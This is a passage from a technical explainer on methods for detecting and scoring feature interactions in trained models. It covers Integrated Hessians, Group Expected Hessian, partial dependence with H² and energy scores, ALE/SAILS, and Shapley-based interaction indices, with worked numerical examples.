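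After this replacement, the scores may no longer describe the original network. Janizek and colleagues cite a proof that the replacement barely changes a network's outputs or its attributions based on first derivatives. The proof does not cover second derivatives, which change a great deal. For the unit max(0, x₁ + x₂), the mixed derivative after smoothing at a point where x₁ + x₂ = 0.5 is 0.235 for β = 1, 0.066 for β = 10 and practically zero for β = 100. Where x₁ + x₂ = 0, the values are 0.25, 2.5 and 25. A score taken at a single input therefore depends as much on the choice of β as on the network.

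As β grows, the peak in the second derivative becomes taller and narrower, but the area under it remains 1 because the unit's slope still rises from 0 to 1 across the bend. A score that adds up second derivatives along a path can therefore converge to a fixed value.

### Integrated Hessians

Janizek and colleagues developed such a score, called Integrated Hessians. It extends Integrated Gradients, an attribution method for single features that follows the straight line from a baseline x′ to the input x. Integrated Gradients averages the output's slope along feature i over this path and multiplies it by the feature's total change:

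φᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + t(x − x′)) dt.

The feature attributions add up to f(x) − f(x′), the change in output from the baseline. Each attribution φᵢ is itself a function of the input, so Janizek and colleagues apply Integrated Gradients again, this time to φᵢ, to measure how much feature j contributes to it.

To do this, they first differentiate φᵢ with respect to xⱼ. When xⱼ changes, a point at fraction t of the path moves only t times as far, so a factor of t appears:

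∂φᵢ/∂xⱼ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) ∫₀¹ t · ∂²f/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ (x′ + t(x − x′)) dt.

They then average this derivative over the points x′ + s(x − x′) and multiply by xⱼ − xⱼ′. At each of these points, feature i has covered only a fraction s of its change, which adds a factor of s. The result is

Γᵢⱼ(x) = (xᵢ − xᵢ′)(xⱼ − xⱼ′) ∫₀¹∫₀¹ st · ∂²f/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ (x′ + st(x − x′)) ds dt.

Each feature also has a term of its own, Γᵢᵢ. Here the product rule adds a first-derivative part, because φᵢ contains xᵢ − xᵢ′ as a factor:

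Γᵢᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) ∫₀¹∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ ds dt + (xᵢ − xᵢ′)² ∫₀¹∫₀¹ st · ∂²f/∂xᵢ² ds dt,

with both derivatives taken at x′ + st(x − x′). In practice, a sum over sample points replaces the integrals. Janizek and colleagues found that fewer than 300 points were enough for any of their problems, and often about 50.

Following a path solves the saturation problem in the sigmoid example. The path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) crosses the steep part of the function, so Γ₁₂ is about 0.18 even though the Hessian entry is almost zero at both ends.

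The path also makes the score less sensitive to β in many cases. For the unit max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1), with the same baseline and input, Γ₁₂ is about 0.06 for β = 1 and 0.169 for β = 10, and it approaches 0.173 as β grows. A larger β makes the bend sharper, which requires more sample points. For a single softplus unit, Janizek and colleagues proved that the number needed grows at most with the square of β. A small β saves computing time, but the scores are for a smoother function than the one the network computes.

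### How the scores divide the output

All the terms of Integrated Hessians add up to the change in output. For a fixed i, the terms Γᵢⱼ sum to φᵢ(x), because Integrated Gradients has the same property and φᵢ is zero at the baseline. Summing over i then gives

Σᵢ Σⱼ Γᵢⱼ(x) = f(x) − f(x′).

Each pair appears twice in this sum, as Γᵢⱼ and Γⱼᵢ, which are equal. Janizek and colleagues argue that without this property the scale of the scores would have no clear meaning. But the property fixes only the total, which can be divided among the scores in many ways.

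Integrated Hessians splits f = x₁x₂, with a baseline of zero, into four equal terms. The mixed derivative is 1 everywhere and the double integral of st is ¼, so Γ₁₂ = Γ₂₁ = x₁x₂/4. Integrated Gradients gives each feature x₁x₂/2, which leaves Γ₁₁ = Γ₂₂ = x₁x₂/4. Half of the product therefore goes to Γ₁₁ and Γ₂₂, which Janizek and colleagues interpret as main effects, even though changing either feature alone from the baseline leaves the output at zero.

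Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Distributing Synergy Functions*, call a function like x₁x₂ a pure interaction and argue that an interaction method should assign all of it to the pair. For two features, they isolate the pure interaction by taking the mixed difference between the input and the baseline, which here gives all of x₁x₂. They also propose a modified version of Integrated Hessians that corrects how the original divides the interaction.

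Doubling the scores would not correct it, because the pair's share depends on the form of the interaction. For x₁ᵃx₂ᵇ with a zero baseline, the two pair terms together receive 2ab/(a + b)² of the output, which is 50% for x₁x₂, 37.5% for x₁³x₂ and 18% for x₁⁹x₂. These differences can reverse a ranking. In x₁⁹x₂ + 0.5x₃x₄, with every feature at 1, the mixed difference is 1 for the first pair and 0.5 for the second, but their totals under Integrated Hessians are 0.18 and 0.25.

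The score can also be zero when features interact. The function max(x₁, x₂) = x₂ + max(0, x₁ − x₂) bends only where x₁ = x₂. At x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1 with a zero baseline, the mixed difference is 2 − 2 − 1 + 0 = −1, so the features interact. But the path from the baseline touches the bend only at its starting point, because x₁ is larger than x₂ everywhere else on it. After softplus smoothing, Γ₁₂ is −0.23 for β = 10 and −0.05 for β = 100. It approaches zero as β grows, so the interaction becomes harder to find as the smoothed network gets closer to the original.

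An accurately calculated nonzero score shows that the smoothed function has an interaction, because the mixed derivative of an additive function is zero everywhere. The size of the score is the share of the output that a particular rule assigns to the interaction, and it can differ greatly from the mixed difference.

### Tests against known interactions

Janizek and colleagues tested the method on simulated data with ten independent Gaussian features. The target was a weighted sum of interactions between 20 of the 45 possible pairs. They ran the test with five types of interaction: tanh(xᵢ + xⱼ), cos(xᵢ + xⱼ), xᵢxⱼ, max(xᵢ, xⱼ) and min(xᵢ, xⱼ). A three-layer ReLU network explained more than 99% of the variation in the target.

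The researchers then adapted a benchmark called Remove and Retrain. They multiplied the top-ranked interaction's term in the target by random noise, because deleting the two features would also have removed their main effects. They retrained the network five times and measured its error, then repeated this for the next interaction. A better ranking puts the largest terms first, so the error rises faster.

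For all five types of interaction, Integrated Hessians raised the error faster than NID, ArchDetect, the plain Hessian and contextual decomposition, which tracks the contribution of a group of features through the layers. Integrated Hessians tied with two scores based on Shapley values, which average a pair's mixed difference over many combinations of the other features and take much longer to compute. With 500 features, Janizek and colleagues estimated that a sampled version of one of these scores would need 1,000 hours for 1,000 inputs. The comparison put NID at a disadvantage because NID gives one ranking for the whole data set, while most of the other methods could rank the pairs separately for each input.

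The 2020 preprint of *Explaining Explanations* also includes a more direct test, which the journal version leaves out. All ten pairs of five independent Gaussian features interacted, with coefficients ranging in size from 10 down to 1. The interactions were products in one data set and maxima and minima in the other. The researchers trained tanh networks and calculated the rank correlation between the scores and the true interactions, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. They made this comparison locally, using the true contributions at each input, and globally, using average absolute scores.

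| Method | Products, global | Products, local | Max/min, global | Max/min, local |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Hessians | 1.000 | 0.991 | 1.000 | 0.313 |
| Shapley Interaction Index | 1.000 | 0.992 | 1.000 | 0.271 |
| Hessian at the input | 1.000 | 0.008 | 1.000 | −0.086 |
| NID | 0.855 | – | 0.878 | – |
| Contextual decomposition | 0.794 | 0.002 | −0.285 | 0.000 |

The plain Hessian did as well as Integrated Hessians at ranking interactions globally. Its local result on products was 0.008, probably because the Hessian entry and the true contribution are different quantities. For 10x₁x₂, the Hessian entry is always 10, while the true contribution is 10 times the product of the two feature values and can have either sign.

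The local result of 0.313 on maxima and minima is a more serious weakness. If the baseline was zero, that may explain part of the drop, because the paths would have met the bends only at their starting points, as in the example above. Every pair in the test interacts, so the test measures whether a method ranks true interactions correctly but can't detect false positives.

Both tests compare the scores with the function that generated the data, which the networks fitted almost exactly. On real data, the function a network learns can differ from the one that generated the data. Janizek and colleagues trained a network on 12,362 measurements of how leukaemia cells responded to pairs of drugs, and found a strong negative interaction between Venetoclax and Artemisinin. External data confirmed it (p = 0.0002). This is good evidence for one pair, but the researchers warn in their preprint that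 a network can learn confounded relationships, and that its interaction scores will then reflect the confounding.

### Averaging over inputs and networks

Integrated Hessians scores one prediction at a time, but scientists often want a single score for a pair of features across a whole data set, with a measure of its uncertainty. *Learning Global Pairwise Interactions with Bayesian Neural Networks* (Cui, Marttinen and Kaski, 2020) obtains both from a Bayesian neural network, which has a probability distribution over its weights instead of one fixed set. The method approximates this distribution by randomly switching off units, with a probability learned for each unit. Each random draw gives a slightly different network and score. A separate linear model handles the main effects, so that the network can be used mainly to model interactions.

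Within one draw, Cui and colleagues have to combine the Hessian entries from all the inputs. Averaging the absolute values keeps every interaction, but the noise adds up because it can no longer cancel. If they take the absolute value after averaging, the noise can cancel, but real interactions can also cancel. For example, the average is zero if the mixed derivative is +2 for half the inputs and −2 for the other half.

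Their solution, Group Expected Hessian, divides the inputs into clusters of nearby points. It averages the second derivative within each cluster, takes the absolute value, and then averages these values across clusters, weighted by cluster size. In the example, two clusters that separate the positive and negative regions would give a score of 2. Cui and colleagues add clusters until the ranking of the pairs stops changing much, which took 11 clusters on their simulated data and between 9 and 15 on three real data sets. They count an interaction as significant if the interval within two standard deviations of its mean score over the draws excludes zero.

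The error in the scores has a proven upper limit proportional to the network's prediction error. Averaging the second derivatives matters because accurate predictions don't guarantee accurate second derivatives at a single point. For example, adding 0.01 · sin(10x₁) · sin(10x₂) to a function changes its output by at most 0.01, but changes its mixed derivative by up to 1.

In simulations with eight features and seven interacting pairs, the method still ranked the true pairs near the top at noise levels where a Shapley-based score for tree ensembles, a regression on products of features, and NID did not. It performed almost as well as a regression that was given the correct formulas. Nearly all the true interaction strengths fell within the method's 95% intervals.

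To measure false positives, Cui and colleagues shuffled the target values in three real data sets 500 times, which destroys every true interaction. The table gives the average share of feature pairs that were still significant under each way of combining the Hessian entries.

| Way of combining | Bike sharing | Energy efficiency | California housing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute value of the average | 1.7% | 1.3% | 1.5% |
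| Group Expected Hessian | 4.2% | 5.1% | 9.7% |
| Average of absolute values | 21% | 8.9% | 100% |

With 95% intervals, the rates should be about 5%. The rates for Group Expected Hessian are close to that for two of the data sets, but the rate for California housing is almost twice as high as it should be, though Cui and colleagues describe the rates as approximately correct. California housing has nine features and therefore 36 pairs, so this rate means three or four false interactions per shuffled data set. The average of absolute values fails completely on the same data, probably because it is positive for any network that isn't exactly additive, and an interval around a positive number can easily exclude zero.

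The researchers also added artificial interactions of increasing strength to the real data. Even with a single cluster, their method was the best or tied for best on the California housing and bike sharing datasets. The tree-based score and the regression did better on the energy efficiency dataset, which has only about 600 data points, too few to train a good network. In their survey, Tsang and colleagues raise the related concern that current methods may not train Bayesian networks accurately enough.

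On the unaltered California data, the top pair was total rooms and population, with a score of 1.53 but a wide interval, from 0.03 to 3.03. Longitude and latitude came second at 0.90, with an interval from 0.24 to 1.56. This second interaction is smaller but much better established, and NID also ranked it first among its groups.

Cui and colleagues applied the same calculation to hidden units instead of input features. They trained image classifiers to recognize a particular pair of handwritten digits, such as a 7 on the left and a 0 on the right, and scored pairs of units in a late layer. In both tasks they tried, the strongest interaction was between a unit that responded most to the correct left digit and one that responded most to the correct right digit. These scores describe the internal computation more directly than a score for two pixels would, because they show how the later layers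 combine the units' values, but they don't show how the earlier layers recognize the digits.

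## Averaging the effect of a pair over the data

A Hessian entry requires a smooth network and describes the function at one input. Partial dependence needs only a model's predictions, so it also works on ReLU networks and tree ensembles. It sets two features to chosen values in every row of the data, keeps the rest of each row, and averages the predictions. For features j and k, Gao and Sun write this average as

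F(a, b) = E[f(X with Xⱼ = a and Xₖ = b)].

Repeating the calculation over a grid of values gives a table of averages called the partial dependence surface. For a continuous feature, Gao and Sun use quantiles as grid values, which spreads the grid evenly over the data. For a categorical feature, they use its levels, weighted by frequency. With 12 values per feature, a surface has 144 cells, and averaging each over 3,000 rows takes 432,000 predictions.

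### From a surface to a score

Suppose the data have only two rows, A and B, which differ in a third feature. Setting x₁ and x₂ to each pair of grid values gives one table of predictions for each row, and the surface is the average of the two tables.

| | Row A: x₂ = 0 | Row A: x₂ = 1 | Row B: x₂ = 0 | Row B: x₂ = 1 | Average: x₂ = 0 | Average: x₂ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ = 1 | 100 | 120 | 100 | 120 | 100 | 120 |
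| x₁ = 2 | 90 | 110 | 90 | 110 | 90 | 110 |
| x₁ = 3 | 70 | 90 | 70 | 170 | 70 | 130 |

The average is the non-additive table used at the start to introduce interactions. Its largest mixed difference is 40, the average of 0 in row A and 80 in row B.

The next step removes the main effects by subtracting the row mean and the column mean from each cell, then adding back the overall mean. The row means of the surface are 110, 100 and 100, the column means are 86.7 and 120, and the overall mean is 103.3. The bottom right cell becomes 130 − 100 − 120 + 103.3 = 13.3. Doing this for every cell gives the interaction table.

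| | x₂ = 0 | x₂ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ = 1 | 6.7 | −6.7 |
| x₁ = 2 | 6.7 | −6.7 |
| x₁ = 3 | −13.3 | 13.3 |

An additive surface would leave zeros in all six entries. Here a single unusual cell affects every entry because the means include it, but the mixed differences are unchanged. Between the first and last rows, the mixed difference is still 13.3 + 6.7 + 13.3 + 6.7 = 40.

Gao and Sun score the pair by the energy of this table, which is the average of its squared entries. Here the energy is 88.9. They prove that the energy equals the mean squared distance from the surface to the nearest additive table.

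Friedman and Popescu's older score, H², divides the energy by the variance of the whole surface. In the example, the variance is 388.9, of which the main effects make up 300 and the interaction 88.9, so H² is 0.23. *Supervised Machine Learning Techniques* (2020) describes this ratio as the proportion of the surface's variation that an additive model leaves unexplained. Some software reports the square root of H², called H. A related version measures the interaction between one feature and all the others together, and *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* (Herbinger, Wright and colleagues, 2023) describes using it to rank features by how much they interact.

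The division makes the score independent of the output's units, so H² is the same whether a model predicts prices in dollars or in thousands of dollars. However, *Interpretable Machine Learning for Survival Analysis* (2024) points out that there are no guidelines for which values indicate a strong or weak interaction, and that estimates can be unstable when software computes H on a random sample of the rows to save time.

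### How the division reverses rankings

Adding 100 to every cell in the x₂ = 1 column of the surface strengthens the main effect of x₂ and leaves the interaction table unchanged. The energy stays at 88.9, but H² falls from 0.23 to 0.02. A strong interaction can therefore have a low H² because its features also have strong main effects.

Gao and Sun show how far this can go with the function

f = 10x₁ + x₁x₂ + εx₃x₄,

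where the features are independent and equally likely to be −1 or 1. The true rule is 10x₁ + x₁x₂, and the last term is a small error that the model has learned. On the surface for x₁ and x₂, the last term averages to zero, which leaves 10a + ab. The main effect 10a has an energy of 100 and the interaction ab has an energy of 1, so H² is 1/101. The surface for x₃ and x₄ is εcd, where c and d are the grid values of the two features. It has no main effects, so its interaction energy of ε² is also its total variance, and H² is 1. This holds for every ε other than zero, so the false pair still ranks first when ε is one in a billion. The energy ranks the true pair first whenever ε is between 0 and 1.

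The general condition follows from the formula. Write Δ for a pair's interaction energy and M for the energy of its main effects. Then

H² = Δ / (M + Δ) = 1 / (1 + M/Δ),

so H² ranks pairs only by the ratio M/Δ. If pair u has more interaction energy than pair v, H² puts v first exactly when

Mᵤ/Δᵤ > Mᵥ/Δᵥ.

In the example, the ratio is 100 for the true pair and 0 for the false one. H² measures the share of a pair's joint effect that is interaction, so 1 is the correct value for x₃ and x₄, whose small joint effect is all interaction. Detection needs the size of the interaction, which the division removes.

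These reversals are common in fitted tree models. Gao and Sun trained XGBoost, a widely used method for building tree ensembles, on twelve functions with known interactions and ranked the feature pairs in each fitted model by both scores. Ranking by energy put 88% of the true pairs in the top 15, compared with 48% for H². Of the false pairs in the top 15 by H², 88% joined two features that had no effect in the true function.

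One run on F4, a formula from the NID benchmark, shows how this happens. Gao and Sun added irrelevant features to bring the total to 30, which gives 435 pairs. The ten true pairs had the ten largest energies, but only five of them were in the top 15 by H². The other ten in the top 15 were pairs of irrelevant features, with energies at least 10,000 times smaller than that of the weakest true pair. Those ten pairs had M/Δ ratios between 8 and 42, while the ratios of the true pairs went up to 112. The number of irrelevant pairs grows with the square of the number of irrelevant features, so H² should do better on data in which most features matter.

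Earlier researchers had met the same problem in other tree models, using the formula

10 sin(πx₁x₂) + 20(x₃ − 0.5)² + 10x₄ + 5x₅

with some irrelevant features added. Greenwell, Boehmke and McCarthy (2018), in *A Simple and Effective Model-Based Variable Importance Measure*, fitted boosted trees and found that H ranked the pairs (x₈, x₉) and (x₇, x₁₀) highest, although none of these four features appears in the formula. Inglis, Parnell and Hurley (2021), in *Visualizing Variable Importance and Variable Interaction Effects in Machine Learning Models*, fitted a random forest. H did identify the true pair, but it also gave high scores to many pairs of irrelevant features, and most of these disappeared without the division.

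There is less evidence on neural networks. Gao and Sun ranked a softplus network's pairs by energy, which put 95% of the true pairs in the top 15, but they did not rank any network's pairs by H². The condition for a reversal follows from algebra, so it applies to any model. How often reversals occur depends on the shape of the faint interactions that a model learns from noise, which may differ between networks and trees.

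The energy also comes with a guarantee that H² lacks. Define the strength of an interaction as the square root of its energy. If every estimated surface differs from the true one by at most half the strength of the weakest true interaction, then every pair with a non-additive true surface ranks above every other pair. The ranking doesn't set a cutoff, so Gao and Sun's full method, LENS, uses a second trained model to decide which pairs to keep.

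### Interactions that average out

The guarantee covers only interactions that averaging doesn't cancel. Suppose the function is x₁x₂x₃, with independent features equal to −1 or 1. The table for x₁ and x₂ is ab in rows where x₃ is 1 and −ab in rows where x₃ is −1. If both kinds of row are equally common, the surface is zero everywhere. The two features interact under the formal definition, because the mixed difference is 4 or −4 in every row, but their energy is zero. The same happens to the other two pairs, so a search of all the pairs finds no interactions.

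Partial cancellation is probably more common in practice. If x₃ is 1 in three quarters of the rows, the surface is 0.5ab and the energy is 0.25, compared with 1 in each row's own table. More generally, an interaction that is positive in one subgroup and negative in another looks weaker after averaging than it is in either subgroup.

Averaging the energies of the separate tables, instead of taking the energy of the average table, would keep these interactions but let noise build up, as it did when Cui and colleagues averaged absolute second derivatives. Another option is to compute three-way tables, which for fifty features means 19,600 triples in addition to the 1,225 pairs.

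### Combinations that never occur

Partial dependence also evaluates the model on inputs unlike any in the data. Suppose a model predicts a city's electricity use from the hour, the strength of the sunlight, and other weather features such as wind. The surface for hour and sunlight includes a cell for full sun at 2 a.m. The surface for sunlight and wind has no such cell, but computing it still puts full sun into rows recorded at night. Using real rows preserves the correlations among the remaining features, but not their correlations with the two features being changed.

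Training constrains the model very little at such inputs. In the earlier example, a network could learn x₁x₂ instead of the true rule x₁² because x₂ was nearly a copy of x₁. If the copy is exact and both features take the values −1, 0 and 1 equally often, the pair has an energy of 0 for a network that computes x₁². For a network that computes x₁x₂, the surface is ab, the energy is 0.44 and H² is 1. This difference in scores comes entirely from the six of the nine grid cells that never occur in the data.

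Using the energy instead of H² doesn't solve this problem. When Inglis and colleagues made x₄ and x₅ correlated, the energy still showed a moderate interaction between them in the random forest, although the formula only adds their effects. They attribute this to bias in the partial dependence curves.

Correlation can also push H² above 1, as *Interpretable Machine Learning for Survival Analysis* notes, even though *Supervised Machine Learning Techniques* gives its range as 0 to 1. On a full grid, the variances of the main effects and the interaction add up to the variance of the surface, so H² can't exceed 1. Friedman and Popescu's original formula instead sums over the data rows, where main effects and interactions can partly cancel. For x₁x₂ − ½x₁², with x₂ again a copy of x₁, the surface varies as ½x₁² over the rows, and the interaction as x₁². The interaction therefore has four times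 the variance of the surface, and H² is 4.

### Small steps from real rows

Accumulated local effects (ALE), a method that Apley and Zhu published in 2020, stays closer to the data. It divides a feature's range into intervals. For each row, it moves the feature only to the two ends of the interval that already contains its value, and takes the difference between the two predictions. It averages these differences within each interval and adds up the averages from left to right. As the intervals shrink, this becomes

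ALEⱼ(x) = ∫ E[∂f/∂xⱼ (z, X₋ⱼ) | Xⱼ = z] dz − constant,

where X₋ⱼ stands for the other features and the integral runs from the feature's lowest value to x. The condition Xⱼ = z restricts each average to rows that really have that value. In the electricity example, the effect of strong sunlight comes from daytime rows only.

This curve describes one feature. The version for two features is a surface, but Heiss, Herbinger and colleagues (2026) object in *SAILS* that such plots are hard to read and that users must already know which pair to plot. Their method finds the features that interact with a chosen feature by using the differences for individual rows, before any averaging.

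For example, the slope of x₁³ + x₂ + 0.5x₁x₂ along x₁ is 3x₁² + 0.5x₂. Among rows with the same x₁, the slope varies only with x₂, and only because of the interaction. SAILS therefore takes each interval of the chosen feature separately. It gets slopes by dividing differences between predictions by the interval's width, so the model being studied doesn't have to be smooth. It then fits a generalized additive model, a sum of one smooth curve per remaining feature, to these slopes. A curve that isn't flat indicates an interaction between its feature and the chosen one.

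SAILS applies an F-test to each curve, combines a feature's p-values across the intervals, and corrects for the number of features tested. It reports an interaction if the corrected p-value is below 0.05. Heiss and colleagues call this a heuristic because the F-test assumes random errors, while the slopes are calculated exactly from the model. For the same reason, a weak interaction can get a very small p-value, so the p-value is a poor measure of the interaction's strength.

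The method addresses unseen combinations but not interactions that average out. In x₁x₂x₃, the slope along x₁ is x₂x₃, and no sum of separate curves for x₂ and x₃ can reproduce that product. If x₂ and x₃ are independent and average zero, the best-fitting curves are flat, so the method misses the interaction. Heiss and colleagues added x₁x₂x₃ to one of their test functions, but x₂ and x₃ also had separate pairwise interactions with x₁, so the test couldn't reveal this failure.

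Their test of correlated features used nine features between −1 and 1, with the target

3x₁ + x₂ + … + x₆ + x₁x₂ + x₁exp(x₃) + x₁²x₄ + x₁²log(|x₅| + 1) + sin(πx₁x₆)

plus noise. The first feature had a correlation of 0.85 with x₄, which interacts with it, and also with x₇, which has no effect at all. Over 30 repetitions with 1,000 rows each, SAILS generally separated the five interacting features from the three irrelevant ones, and it correctly treated x₇ as non-interacting. Heiss and colleagues call the error rates "acceptably low" in all their settings, but they give box plots of the p-values and no rates. Thirty repetitions also can't establish a low rate very precisely. Even zero false alarms for x₇ would be consistent with a true rate of nearly 10%.

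A more important limitation is that these results come from applying SAILS to the true function instead of a trained model. The true function is correct even at combinations of feature values that never occur, so the test leaves out the errors that ALE is meant to avoid. The test does show that SAILS doesn't mistake correlation for interaction when the function is correct.

Heiss and colleagues also applied SAILS to fitted additive models, XGBoost and support vector machines, but not to neural networks. When they allowed a model to learn only the true interactions, SAILS reported no others in most cases. For the support vector machines, it often reported interactions with every feature. Some of these may be real interactions in the fitted function, but nobody knows which interactions those models learned.

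Staying close to the data also limits what SAILS can describe. Besides detecting interactions, SAILS compares the shapes of the curves across intervals of x₁ to check whether each interaction is a product of a function of x₁ and a function of the other feature. Because x₁ and x₄ had a correlation of 0.85, each interval of x₁ contained only a narrow range of x₄. No value of x₄ occurred in all the intervals, so the check was impossible for that pair.

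The method can also overfit. In these tests, each interval contained about 53 rows, and each additive model had roughly 50 coefficients. Heiss and colleagues propose using the quality of the fit to warn of interactions among three or more features, but the fit was almost perfect even when they added such interactions.

They then applied SAILS to an XGBoost model of electricity use in Tetouan, Morocco, with solar radiation as the chosen feature. The curves for strong radiation covered only daytime hours, as intended. The test found that all six other features interacted with radiation, with p-values from about 10⁻²⁵⁰ for the hour to 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ for wind speed, so the 0.05 threshold excluded none of them.

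## Switching features off for a single prediction

Partial dependence and ALE describe a model's behaviour across a whole data set. To explain one prediction, such as a network's rating of a particular film review, researchers often switch some features off, leave the others as they are, and record how the output changes. They call this masking. Masking needs only the network's outputs, as partial dependence does. It can also detect an interaction when all the inputs it compares lie on flat parts of the function, which the Hessian cannot do.

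Write v(S) for the output when the features in the set S are on and all the others are off. For two features i and j, let T be the set of other features that are on. The mixed difference is then

Δᵢⱼ(T) = v(T ∪ {i, j}) − v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T ∪ {j}) + v(T).

The set T is the context. With p features, a pair has 2^(p−2) possible contexts. In *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) describe a large family of interaction scores as weighted sums of these mixed differences. These scores differ only in how much weight they give each context.

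### What replaces a missing feature

Most networks can't run with an input missing, so switching a feature off means putting a baseline in its place. Jumelet and Zuidema (2023), in *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models*, compare several kinds of baseline on networks trained to recognize artificial languages. The simplest is a fixed value for each feature:

v(S) = f(features in S from the input, the rest from the baseline).

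The scores then describe the change from one reference input, the baseline, to the input of interest. The baseline might be a row of blank tokens for text or a black picture for images. The choice of baseline can even change the sign of a score. For x₁x₂ at the input (1, 1), the mixed difference is 1 with a baseline of (0, 0) but −1 with a baseline of (2, 0). A feature that already has its baseline value can't show any interaction, because switching it off changes nothing. With a black baseline, the black parts of a photograph always score zero, even if the network relies on them.

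A second option is to draw the missing values from the data, independently of the features that stay on:

v(S) = E[f(features in S from the input, the rest from a random row)].

This is the average output with the features in S held fixed and the others varying as they do in the data. When S contains two features, it is one point on their partial dependence surface. Jumelet and Zuidema report that Lundberg and Lee adopted it in 2017 because it is easier to compute than an average that respects correlations. They also report a later causal argument from Janzing and colleagues, that removing a feature is an intervention and should break its dependence on the remaining features. However, the averaging can hide interactions. If half the rows in the example above are (0, 0) and half are (2, 0), the mixed differences of 1 and −1 cancel.

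The missing values can also come from a distribution that depends on the features that stay on:

v(S) = E[f(X), given that the features in S have their values from the input].

This is the best estimate of the output for someone who knows only the features in S. Computing it requires a model of how the features depend on each other. For text, one approach uses BERT, a language model that can fill in missing words. The same choice arises when scoring single features, and *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2020) contrasts fixed baselines with conditional averages.

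Only the conditional draws aim to keep masked inputs realistic. A fixed baseline can produce a sentence that is mostly blanks, and independent draws can combine 2 a.m. with full sun. Jumelet and Zuidema warn that a model may behave erratically on inputs outside its training distribution. If it does, the score partly reflects outputs that training never constrained.

But conditional draws can produce an interaction where the function has none. Suppose again that x₂ is an exact copy of x₁ in the data, and that both take the values −1, 0 and 1 equally often. The table gives the mixed difference at the input (1, 1) for three functions.

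| Baseline | f = x₁ | f = x₁² | f = x₁x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at zero | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Independent draws | 0 | 0 | 1.67 |
| Conditional draws | −1 | −0.33 | −0.33 |

With conditional draws, even f = x₁ gets a score of −1 because the features are correlated in the data. Knowing either feature reveals the other, so the expected output rises from 0 to 1 whether x₁, x₂ or both are known, and the score is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. Conditional draws also can't distinguish x₁² from x₁x₂, because the two functions give the same value on every row.

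Fixed and independent baselines distinguish x₁² from x₁x₂, and they give an interaction score of zero for any function in which the two features are additive, so they are better for finding interactions in the fitted function. Like partial dependence, though, they can distinguish x₁² from x₁x₂ only by evaluating the model on inputs that never occur in the data.

### One pair, two mixed differences

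Even with a fixed baseline, a pair can have several reasonable scores. Take

f = x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃

at the input (1, 1, 1), with a baseline of zero. Three features give eight masked inputs. The output is 2 when all the features are on, 1 when only x₃ is off, and 0 for the other six. The mixed difference of x₁ and x₂ is therefore 1 when x₃ is off and 2 when x₃ is on. A single score for the pair has to combine the two numbers somehow.

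The Harsanyi dividend, also known as the Möbius coefficient, uses only the first of them. For any group of features S, it is

m(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S|−|T|) v(T), summed over all subsets T of S,

where |S| is the number of features in S. It measures what the group adds beyond the contributions of its smaller subsets. For a pair, this is the mixed difference with every other feature off, so x₁ and x₂ score 1. The dividend of all three features is 2 − 1 = 1, because the pair already accounts for half of the output of 2. All the other dividends are zero, so the nonzero ones match the two terms of the formula.

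The argument for the dividend is that, for every masked input, the dividends of every group whose features are all on add up exactly to the output, and no other set of coefficients has this property. Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli (2026), in *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions*, call the dividend a principled way to separate pure interactions, but point out that p features give 2ᵖ terms, which is more than a trillion for forty features.

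A list of dividends for pairs alone can also miss interactions. The dividend of x₁ and x₃ is zero, although the two features interact through the three-way term. Two features have no interaction at the masked inputs only if every group that contains both has a dividend of zero. Even then, they may interact at other inputs. For x₁(1 − x₁)x₂ at (1, 1), every masked output is zero, yet the features interact when x₁ is 0.5.

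### Averaging over contexts

Other methods include the effects of larger interactions in the scores for pairs. They build on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. Applied to a network, the rule switches the features on one at a time in a random order and credits each feature with the change in output that follows. A feature's Shapley value is its average credit over all orders.

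Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), in *Faith-Shap*, review four axioms that together allow only this value for single features:

- **Linearity:** when two functions are added, their scores add too.
- **Symmetry:** features with interchangeable roles get equal scores.
- **Dummy:** a feature that never affects the output gets zero.
- **Efficiency:** the scores add up to the change in output from the baseline.

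The four axioms extend naturally to groups of features, but many scores then satisfy all of them. Each index for pairs therefore needs a further condition to define it uniquely.

The Shapley interaction index, which Grabisch and Roubens characterized in 1999, gives up efficiency and adds a recursive axiom. The score for i and j must equal the Shapley value of i when j is always on, minus the Shapley value of i when j is always off. This leads to

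Σ [ |T|! (p − |T| − 2)! / (p − 1)! ] · Δᵢⱼ(T), summed over all contexts T.

Each group of contexts with the same number of other features on gets the same total weight. In the example, each of the two contexts has a weight of ½, so the score is (1 + 2)/2 = 1.5. The recursive axiom gives the same number. Switching on x₁ adds nothing when x₂ is off, but when x₂ is always on, it adds 1 before x₃ is switched on and 2 after, so the Shapley value of x₁ is then 1.5.

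Without efficiency, the scores no longer add up to the change in output from the baseline. The Shapley values of the three single features sum to 2, which is the whole change, and the scores for the three pairs add 2.5 more.

Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, proposed an index that keeps efficiency. The user first sets a maximum group size, which is two here. Each single feature scores only the change from switching it on alone, and each pair scores

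Σ [ 2 |T|! (p − |T| − 1)! / p! ] · Δᵢⱼ(T).

*Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) explains that this is also an average over random orders. The context consists of the features that come before both members of the pair. In the example, x₃ comes before both x₁ and x₂ in a third of the orders, so the score is ⅔ × 1 + ⅓ × 2 = 4/3.

This index adds a condition called the interaction distribution axiom, which covers pure interactions, where the output is 1 if every feature in some group is on and 0 otherwise. If the group is larger than the maximum size, only its subsets of exactly the maximum size may receive a nonzero score. In the example, the three-way dividend of 1 is therefore split equally among the three pairs. The pairs end up with 4/3, ⅓ and ⅓, and the single features with zero, for a total of 2.

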